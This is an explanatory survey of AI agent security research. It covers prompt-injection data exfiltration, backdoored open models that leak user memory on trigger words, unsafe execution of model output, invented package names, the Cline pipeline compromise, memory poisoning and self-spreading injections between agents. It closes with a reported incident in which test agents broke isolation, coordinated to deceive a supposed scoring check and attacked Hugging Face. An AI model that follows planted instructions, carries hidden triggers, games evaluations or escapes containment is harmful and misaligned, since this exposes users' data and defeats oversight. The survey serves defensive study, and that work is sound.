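*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often an agent leaks data, which a single demonstration of a product flaw cannot show. The team, at eBay, built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and ran it entirely on the team's own machines. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context, which also contained sensitive data such as an invented access key. The page contained an instruction to make a web request that included the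 key, presented as a routine technical check.

The researchers planted the text in the title, the description, the body or the wording of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to supply the key either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the sixteen combinations thirty times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text was the cause.

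In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received the harmless summary they had asked for, while the key was sent out in a separate request. A checker that reads only replies would have passed nearly all of these runs. The user might not have found the cause either, because it was in the page's description field, which browsers do not normally display.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes an attack by Zenity on Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser with a built-in agent. The user asked the agent to handle a calendar invitation that contained planted text. The agent read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, but still returned the expected answer about the invitation. Perplexity fixed the problem before Zenity published it.

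#### Splitting the data

In half of the Silent Egress runs, the planted text told the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each one in its own request. A filter that checks for complete keys then receives only a few characters at a time. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent the key whole, but in only 26.3% when it split the key.

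Part of that drop reflects failed attacks rather than better concealment. Averaged over the combinations, at least one request reached the attacker's server in 99% of runs with a whole key and 77% of runs with a split key. Longer instructions gave the small model more chances to go wrong. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but do not report it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have recovered the complete key.

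The paper also reports that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in 15.8% of the split runs. This cannot be right under the paper's definition, because a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. Even so, a defence that examines requests one at a time can miss data that a defence looking at the whole session might catch.

#### Which defences worked

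The team then tested each defence in thirty runs against the easiest version of the attack, in which the text was in the body of the page and the key was kept whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted the request | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
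| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block-list of suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The defences in the prompt did poorly. Markers alone changed nothing, as the role experiments by Ye and colleagues would suggest. Adding markers to the warning protected three more runs out of thirty than the warning alone, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

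The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The agent attempted the leak every time, but the list blocked every attempt because ordinary code checked each request after the model made it. The block therefore didn't depend on how well the model resisted planted text.

The other three zeros deserve less weight. The block-list, which Lan and colleagues call "redirect detection", rejects numeric addresses, certain unusual domain endings and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". It does not follow redirects. Their own example attack used the word "collect", which a real attacker would replace with another word.

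The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text while the filter is active, but the filter inspects finished requests, and nothing they describe would have revealed it to the model. Either something else must have differed between those runs and the undefended ones, or chance played a part, which is hard to believe over thirty runs. The word filter's result has the same problem to a lesser degree, since there were only seven attempts to block.

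A list of allowed domains also gives less protection in a real company than in this test, where the attacker's domain was clearly an outside one. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can use compromised legitimate sites, or trusted sites that redirect visitors. EchoLeak and SearchLeak are examples of the broader weakness, because they sent data through Teams and Bing, which were both on the allowed list. Varonis therefore recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches URLs on request as a possible way for data to leave.

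The 88% rate is almost useless as an estimate of how often current products leak. The researchers used one small model, put the secret directly into its context and gave it minimal standing instructions, a setup they acknowledge favours the attacker. They still call their rates a lower bound because they expect cleverer wording to succeed more often. They also conjecture that more capable models might follow planted instructions more faithfully, but Ye and colleagues found the opposite for plain injections, which almost never worked on most of the newer models they tested. The separation between reply and request carries over to stronger models because it comes from giving an agent tools, not from a weakness in qwen2.5.

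### Agents altered in training

All the attacks so far depend on text that an outsider gets into the agent's context, or at least into a link the user clicks. Back-Reveal, an attack described in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026), does not need such text. It uses a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger occurs.

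An attacker trains an open model further and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. A user downloads the model and runs it on his own machine. When he asks a question containing a trigger such as "donepezil", the name of an Alzheimer's drug, the model calls the tool that reads its saved notes about him. It encodes the notes and puts them in the URL of a request that looks like an ordinary documentation search but goes to the attacker's server. The user still gets a helpful answer.

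Zhang and Pei trained this behaviour into three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples per trigger. They tested triggers of one to five words in three subject areas. The models made the leaking sequence of tool calls in response to 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they did so for at most 0.3% of unrelated questions. The altered models scored less than 1% below the originals on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation quality, so a buyer trying one out would probably not notice the change.

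The server can also draw out more data by returning a relevant page with hints that lead the model to ask the user for missing details. When the hints were explicit instructions, 40.3% of the pages passed both relevance ranking and the NeMo Guardrails filter, and 27.1% passed when the filter was LLM Guard. After a second model reworded the hints as statements of fact, the figures rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. Both filters check only the text that a search returns, so the first batch of data has already gone out in the search before they run.

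Zhang and Pei calculated how much a longer conversation would reveal, but did not measure it. They assume a user who has ten personal details and keeps answering, and a model that can leak two new details per turn. They estimate that about 7.8 details would leak after five turns and call this an upper bound. Their printed formula gives between 5.2 and 6.5 with their measured rates, so even the bound is uncertain. Their estimate falls to 0.8 details if, at each turn, the conversation has only a one in four chance of continuing as the attacker wants.

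The attack works only if the victim chooses the altered model, gives it both a memory and a web tool, and lets the web tool contact any server. Zhang and Pei argue that this is common among people who run open models themselves, but concede that hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. They ran all their experiments in a sandbox with invented users and report no case of such a model in circulation.

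Under these conditions, Willison's advice to keep untrusted content away from an agent with private data would not help, because the model itself is the untrusted component. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not help either, because the attack does not use prompt injection. Zhang and Pei propose, but did not test, checking where a model came from, restricting which servers its tools can contact, inspecting requests for long encoded strings, and preventing a single run from both reading private memory and making an arbitrary web request.

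## Output that other programs execute

Databases, web browsers and shells execute the text they receive, so an agent's output can leak or delete records, or install software.

### Improper output handling

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this failure as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. Validation checks that the output has the expected form, and sanitisation removes or neutralises anything the receiving program might wrongly execute. The fault therefore lies in the software between the model and the receiving program. Because people can influence a model's output through its prompt, OWASP compares the failure to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

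Improper output handling can do damage without prompt injection, which concerns the model's input. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database, the model writes the query, and the software runs it unchecked. Improper output handling also differs from overreliance, which means believing an answer too readily and which OWASP's more recent lists cover under "misinformation". A wrong invoice total from the office assistant is misinformation even if the browser displays it safely, whereas a reply with the right total is improperly handled if the browser runs part of it as a script.

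The failure fell in OWASP's rankings from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that it is now tenth. OWASP's announcement of the new list (2026) mentions updated rankings but doesn't give the full order or explain the drop. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs, "It dropped because everything above it got more urgent". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) interprets the drop the same way and notes that the entry has expanded to include terminals that act on control codes hidden in text, and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, as Copilot's chat window did in EchoLeak.

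The risk's tenth-place ranking is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to a company that runs agents. Practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the ranking and a record of 6,639 incidents determines the rest, so a risk can fall simply because voters worry more about others. The list also covers models as components of an application. According to the project leads quoted by Help Net Security, the risk belongs on OWASP's separate list for agents once a model has tools and memory.

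### Data and commands in one string

Programs often build a command by joining a fixed part to a variable part. The receiving program gets a single string and uses punctuation to interpret each part. In SQL, the language of most databases, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. On a web page, an angle bracket can open a tag that introduces a script, and in a shell, a semicolon ends one command so that another can begin. A variable part that contains one of these characters can therefore change the command.

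Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant how much the company owes a supplier called O'Brien. The model provides the name, and the payments tool pastes it into a query that a programmer wrote in advance:

`SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'O'Brien'`

The database reads `'O'` as the supplier's whole name, can't parse what follows, and returns an error. This happened without an attack, but the error shows that the database treated the characters after the apostrophe as part of the command. If they had been valid SQL, it would have executed them, and the clerk might have received every supplier's invoices.

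A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately:

Query: `SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

Value: `O'Brien`

The database works out the structure of the query before it uses the value. The question mark marks the place for one value, which the database compares with the names in the supplier column. It now treats the apostrophe as a character in the name. If the model wrote SQL instead of a name, the database would look for a supplier with that text as its name and find none. This protection holds even if an attacker controls all of the model's output, because the database can't run any part of the value as a command.

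Browsers need a different technique, called output encoding, which replaces each special character with a code that the browser displays but does not execute. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that both techniques work because the receiving program can distinguish commands from values, or markup from words. A language model can't make this kind of distinction, as David C pointed out about prompts. The encoding also has to suit the program that receives the text. Text made safe for a web page may still be dangerous in a database query, so a single clean-up step straight after the model won't protect every program that later uses the text.

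A parameter keeps a value from changing the structure of the query, but the value can still be wrong. If the assistant writes "O'Byrne" by mistake, the database returns the wrong supplier's invoices. A parameter also does not check whether the clerk is entitled to see those invoices.

### Queries and programs written by the agent

Parameters can only fill gaps in a query that already exists. The clerk might ask which suppliers the company has paid later this year than it did last year, and no programmer has prepared a query for that. If the agent writes the whole query, the model determines its structure, so there is no fixed template to protect. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. They would not prevent the table deletion in OWASP's own example, because the model's query is valid SQL and does what it appears to do.

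The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* goes further, advising developers never to execute model output automatically and to use strict query builders where possible. A query builder is ordinary code that assembles a query from approved tables, columns and conditions, so the model only chooses among them. This suits a reporting tool that handles a few familiar types of question. But coding agents such as Codex are built to run the commands they write, so following the Centre's advice would effectively mean not using them.

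Protecting the database does not protect other places where software executes a model's output. Coralogix's *LLMs Insecure Output Handling* describes a 2024 flaw in Vanna.AI, a tool that answers questions about databases. The model wrote an SQL query, then Python code to chart the results. The software passed the Python code to a function that runs any text as a program, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code even if the SQL was checked perfectly.

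#### Narrow permissions

Even if nobody can predict what the agent will write, the company can limit what the resulting command can do. The office assistant could query the database through an account with read-only access to three tables. A generated query to delete the invoices would then fail, whether an attacker had prompted it or the model had misunderstood the clerk. Respan gives an example of the common mistake, in which a tool meant only to read data connects through an account that can also update and delete it.

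Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that this moves the problem to a layer that security teams control. The database enforces its permissions every time, whether or not the model follows a planted instruction. He also recommends credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked.

An agent with a read-only database account can still disclose everything it can read. It can also overload the database with a badly written query, so its queries need time limits. An agent that changes data needs wider permissions. For example, an assistant that corrects payments must be able to write to the payments table, and database permissions can't block fraudulent corrections while allowing proper ones.

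#### Sandboxes

A sandbox applies the same idea to whole programs. It can limit their memory, running time, and access to files and the network. If it holds only a temporary copy of the project, code that deletes every file it can find destroys only that copy. This protection depends on the sandbox working as described, and Microsoft's did not in one of the ReLeak attacks.

A sandbox protects the machine on which the agent works, but not the people who later run the finished program somewhere else. Suppose a coding agent writes the payments tool and joins the supplier's name to the query as text. The code runs without problems in the sandbox and passes a test that uses the name "Smith". The company then installs it on a live server, where anyone who can supply a name can attack it with SQL injection. According to Respan, the 2026 version of OWASP's entry also covers insecure code that assistants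 generate at scale.

#### Review

Someone has to inspect that code before it leaves the sandbox. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the database company Liquibase, argues in the ReversingLabs article that verification should happen outside the model for any agent that touches production systems. Tests, code scanners and human reviewers can each do part of this work.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, doubts that inspection can secure an agent. He says people can scan and approve traditional software because it is fixed, whereas an agent's behaviour is new each time, and nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection is strong against approving an agent once and then trusting whatever commands it writes, but much weaker against reviewing the code it produces, which is fixed once it is in a file. Detecting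 failures quickly also helps little when a command deletes the only copy of something.

### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published. A developer gives an installer the package's name, and the installer downloads the package from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that uses a package that has never existed.

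In the best-known study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and compared the recommended packages with the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

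An invented package name is only a nuisance while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. But an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it. The same line of generated code then installs the attacker's package, which runs with the permissions of whoever ran the installer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is or plant any text for the model to read.

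An attacker has to guess which package names the models will invent, and the study suggests that this is feasible. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared in all ten reruns. An attacker could therefore ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, collect the invented names that recur, and register them.

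These rates are out of date because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that generated code without checking it. An agent in 2026 can search the registry or try to install the package, notice the error and correct the name. That check stops working once someone registers the wrong name, because the package then exists. A company gets better protection from a list of packages it has already examined and an installer that refuses all others, although developers then have to wait when they need a new package.

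### The Cline release

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, showed how an agent in a build pipeline can harm people who never used the agent. A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turns source code into a published release. Cline's maintainers had added a job in which Anthropic's Claude read and sorted new issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on GitHub.

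According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent had permission to run shell commands and edit files. The job pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. This resembles pasting a supplier's name into a database query, except that prompts have no equivalent of query parameters, which keep data separate from instructions. A title worded as an instruction could therefore lead the agent to write a command, which the shell would execute.

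The sorting job did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline, but Khan explains in *Clinejection* that it could tamper with a cache, a store of files that different jobs reuse to save time. The jobs that published Cline's nightly test versions loaded files from that cache and held publishing credentials, which gave the same access as those for the main releases. A stranger could therefore use the title of a bug report to tamper with the software on users' computers.

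Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, says it existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that the maintainers ignored his last email, sent on 7 February, and removed the faulty job about half an hour after he published his findings on 9 February. It also lists test issues that an attacker's account opened and closed on 31 January. In an update that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan says he confirmed the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository, and that someone else found his demonstration there and used it against Cline.

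Removing the job did not cancel any credentials already stolen. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the token used in the attack to the sorting job and reports that the maintainers had failed to revoke it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, as summarised in skybrian-links' *Postmortem* (2026), an unauthorised party used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The maintainers had published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m.

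The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the altered version, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Each included OpenClaw, an agent that nobody had asked for, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release delivered no malicious code. The harm was mild only because the intruder chose to add OpenClaw, when the same token would have let them publish something far worse.

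The agent didn't need a shell to sort issues. If it could only have read an issue and attached a label, the worst result of a planted title would have been a wrong label. Cline has since changed how it publishes to npm, and GitHub now confirms the publishing job's identity at each release. Cline therefore no longer needs a stored token that a thief could still use eight days after the maintainers fixed the original flaw. The change would not stop an intruder who could tamper with the publishing job, because GitHub would confirm that job's identity too.

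## Corruption of later reasoning, memory and other agents

The Cline attack reached users through a cache that one automated job could alter and another job read. An agent's own output can carry errors into later steps in a similar way. If the office assistant misreads a figure, the wrong figure stays in its context for the next step, and the assistant may later copy it into its saved notes or a message to another agent. As the figure is passed along, less of the original evidence usually accompanies it.

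### Errors in the next step

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step has no effect on the others. The chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. More generally, if each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that the agent can complete without error with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

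At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation to show that a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. It is too pessimistic in that real agents correct some mistakes, but it can also be too optimistic, because the same researchers found that models make more mistakes after they have already made some.

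#### The running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have done so in 86% of runs.

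Accuracy also declined as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model got the addition right, even if the previous total it added to was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just earlier errors being counted again. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

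Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

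Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

An agent can't always ignore what it wrote earlier, though. Keeping only the last few turns in the context also helped a model without reasoning, but a running total depends only on the latest entry. An assistant that lost its earlier steps might forget which invoice the clerk had asked about. Telling the models to recheck their totals every turn helped less. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

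#### Later results

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, give some reason to doubt that reasoning solves the problem in general. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and left it uncorrected. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, results fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini had reasoning turned on, but these combined figures don't show how much it helped. The coding problems were ones that the model had failed on its first attempt, so 40% is not an estimate for ordinary programming.

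In tests on smaller models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Nam and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding invented errors to the conversations used in training. The resulting models did 43–60% better in bad contexts than models that had the same training without the errors.

Recovery also varies with the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on problems that reward step-by-step computation, but less often than ordinary models on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

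Information that an agent carries forward from step to step seems especially vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues' models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them, but they did worse when they had to keep a running total. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family accurately kept a simpler count, adding one each time, over runs in which a running total would have gone wrong. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged that count far more than it did the processing of the current item.

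Office tasks often reuse information from earlier steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an incorrect early table, identifier or assumption as if it were correct, and produce a result that is internally consistent but wrong. For example, if an agent left a filter out of its first database query, every later total would be too high, but the totals would still agree with one another.

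Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures resembled it on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-total experiment because they depend on the researchers' reading of each failure, and nobody reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed.

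#### Cleaning up the history

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting old mistakes from an agent's history prevents new ones, using newer models. In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 moments at which an agent had just saved a wrong entry, restored each situation exactly, edited the history in different ways, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

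A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct entry raised the share of upcoming squares that ended up correct to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct entry, although the grid still contained the wrong one. This lowered the share to 44%, compared with 50% for the original history. The correct entry was in the context in both cases, but the rewritten history gave the model no reason to correct the grid.

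Some of the difference may be due to who appeared to be speaking, since the note came from the user and the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own action. Most runs also reached their step limit, which may have hurt some versions more than others.

A second experiment used simulated office and shopping applications in which an agent had tried to change a database. The researchers controlled whether the change had happened and whether the history reported that it had. The table gives the share of tasks that two models then completed.

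| | Change made | Change not made |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 49% | 28% |
| History reports failure | 38% | 45% |

False reports of success and of failure both did harm, and false reports of success did the most. In the agent runs that supplied the grids, false reports of success arose without interference. Of 1,074 runs in which the agent declared the task finished, 393 left a wrong entry that the agent's own record listed as successfully saved.

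Software that summarises a long history, as Codex does, therefore needs to keep unresolved mistakes in the summary, though a summary can't reverse an action. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that returns the environment to an earlier state but keeps a lesson from the failed attempt, which raised success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach that saves matching copies of the context and the environment. Both approaches need an environment that the software controls, such as a company's own database, so they can't recall an email that a supplier has already read.

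### Poisoned memory

Rolling back one run doesn't help if the error has already reached the agent's long-term memory. According to Microsoft (2026), memory poisoning occurs when an outsider inserts unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. The assistant then treats them as the user's legitimate preferences.

Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to summarise a supplier's web page about delivery terms. One sentence on the page claims that her company has agreed to accept changes to the supplier's bank details without a telephone check. The assistant summarises the delivery terms correctly. When the session ends, its memory software picks out facts to keep and saves a note that this supplier needs no telephone check.

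Six weeks later, an email arrives with a new account number. The software searches the memory for the supplier's name and puts the note into the context. The assistant then changes the account without suggesting a call. The web page is no longer in the context, and the note is in the assistant's own words, so it looks like company policy.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the same process in two formulas. The memory after session *t* is

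*M<sub>t</sub>* = *U*(*M<sub>t−1</sub>*, *τ<sub>t</sub>*),

where *τ<sub>t</sub>* is the record of the session and *U* is whatever the software does to extract and merge memories. At the start of the next session, the software retrieves

*c<sub>t+1</sub>* = *ρ*(*M<sub>t</sub>*, *x<sub>t+1</sub>*),

where *x<sub>t+1</sub>* is the user's new request and *ρ* is the search. The attacker inserts text into a tool result, such as the web page. Because that result is part of *τ<sub>t</sub>*, the text can pass through *U* into the memory and return through *ρ*, even though the attacker never touches the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

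#### From AgentPoison to sleeper attacks

Two earlier attacks established this line of research. AgentPoison (2024) planted malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base, and MINJA (2025) added such entries to memory using only ordinary queries. Researchers have since criticised some early attacks as unrealistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that Zombie Agents, an attack through malicious web pages, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Memory software that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

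*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) traced attacks from a document or web page to a later conversation, measuring separately whether the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it and acted on it. GPT-5.5 saved false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%, but these rates cover only the first stage. If an assistant hypothetically saved every false memory, retrieved half of them and acted on half of those, the attack would succeed a quarter of the time. However, each later conversation is another chance for a saved memory to do harm.

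*MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack that can plant text in an agent's memory even when the memory software saves only what seems important. The attack also survives two common defences, filters for unnatural text and paraphrasing. An unrelated benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), shows that defences that check entries as they are saved become much less effective against anything subtler than a direct falsehood, such as a false claim spread over several entries or one that has no effect until a particular subject comes up.

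*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving information aggressively helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. For example, an assistant that remembers every supplier's delivery terms is also the most likely to remember the false sentence about telephone checks.

#### Planted recommendations

Businesses have already tried to plant memories for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant's memory. The companies had put them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, as in SearchLeak. The prompt combined a request for a summary of the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend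 it in future.

The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. It notes that results vary between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. But the harm from a successful attempt would be hard to detect, because a user who asks for accounting software and gets a plausible recommendation has no particular reason to check the assistant's memory. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may then trust comments that strangers leave there.

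#### Review, expiry and approval

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. Review works well for an obvious advertisement but less well for the note about telephone checks, which the clerk might assume a colleague had added. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This could reveal the saved entry, but an assistant that has kept only the note can't identify the claim's original source.

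If memories expired after thirty days, the note would have disappeared before the email arrived. But the attacker could send the email sooner or plant the sentence again. Expiry also deletes useful facts, such as the clerk's instruction to pay a particular supplier in euros.

Approval lets the user check a note before it is saved. If the assistant asked the clerk whether to save the note while she was still reading about delivery terms, she would probably realise that she had never said anything about telephone checks. Approval would help her less with a claim spread over several entries, because each might look harmless. If the assistant asked about every note, she would soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense to ask only about entries that could change a payment, a recipient or a security check, and to label each stored entry with its source.

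The telephone check itself belongs in the payments system, where a false note in the assistant's memory can't switch it off.

An agent's memory can also be corrupted without an attacker. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, warns that an agent that saves its past attempts as examples gets worse if it mistakes plausible failures for successes. The clerk's approval would help only if she could tell those failures from successes.

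### Messages between agents

A message from one agent to another becomes part of the second agent's context, where it can work as an instruction or as a fact. Suppose the company replaces its assistant with two agents, one that reads mail and one that makes payments. A planted email could lead the mail agent to write "Pay this invoice today", which the payments agent might obey because it normally takes instructions from the mail agent. The email could also lead the mail agent to report that the supplier has confirmed its new account number. A filter for planted commands would not catch that report because it contains no instruction.

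The payments agent can't easily catch the false report either. It receives the mail agent's conclusion without the email, so it can't see that the email was the only source.

#### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a planted instruction can spread through a group of agents. The instruction tells an agent to do something harmful and to copy the instruction into its own output, where the next agent reads it and does the same. The attack worked even when the agents did not share all of their messages. Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, which marks messages that come from other agents. It considerably reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards, but the models they tested are now old.

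*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time without special protection and 4.2% of the time with four defences added to the system's design. At the lower rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

#### MAST and its successors

Groups of agents often fail even when nobody attacks them. Cemri and colleagues classified such failures in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which human experts examined five systems working on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The researchers tried giving the agents clearer roles and organising them better, but neither was enough to solve the problem. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the dataset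 later grew to more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven systems.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares of three broad categories of failure from an earlier count covering more than 200 runs. About 42% of the failures came from how people had specified or designed the system, 37% from poor coordination between agents, and 21% from missing or faulty checks. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often such systems fail. They also depend on the older models and systems used in those runs.

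"Poor coordination" can be a misleading name for the second category. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a single system and put 32.3% of failures in this category. The largest part, 13.2%, came from agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which a lone agent can also do. Agents that ignored one another's input or withheld information accounted for only 2.7%. In this system, more reliable messages would have prevented few of the failures.

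Later studies cover situations that MAST does not. MAST's agents shared a workspace and a coordinator, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't happen there, but new ones can, such as one agent never discovering what another could have done for it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in multi-round discussions, but it covers only discussions that reached a wrong answer. The same failures may occur in successful discussions, so finding one in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

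#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes unusually detailed evidence of how agents respond to one another's messages.

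Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in, and one of them confirmed the method by extracting a real code and comparing it with the calculated one. Submitting a calculated code would have earned full marks.

The agents did not submit these codes because they had concluded, from a paper about the test, that the scoring program would read their records and reject any code they had not obtained by the intended route. OpenAI had not built such a check. But the agent that started the message board told its successor that the scoring was strict, and the successor coordinated hundreds of agents in efforts to deceive the supposed check. During this work, the agents searched for information about the scoring, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

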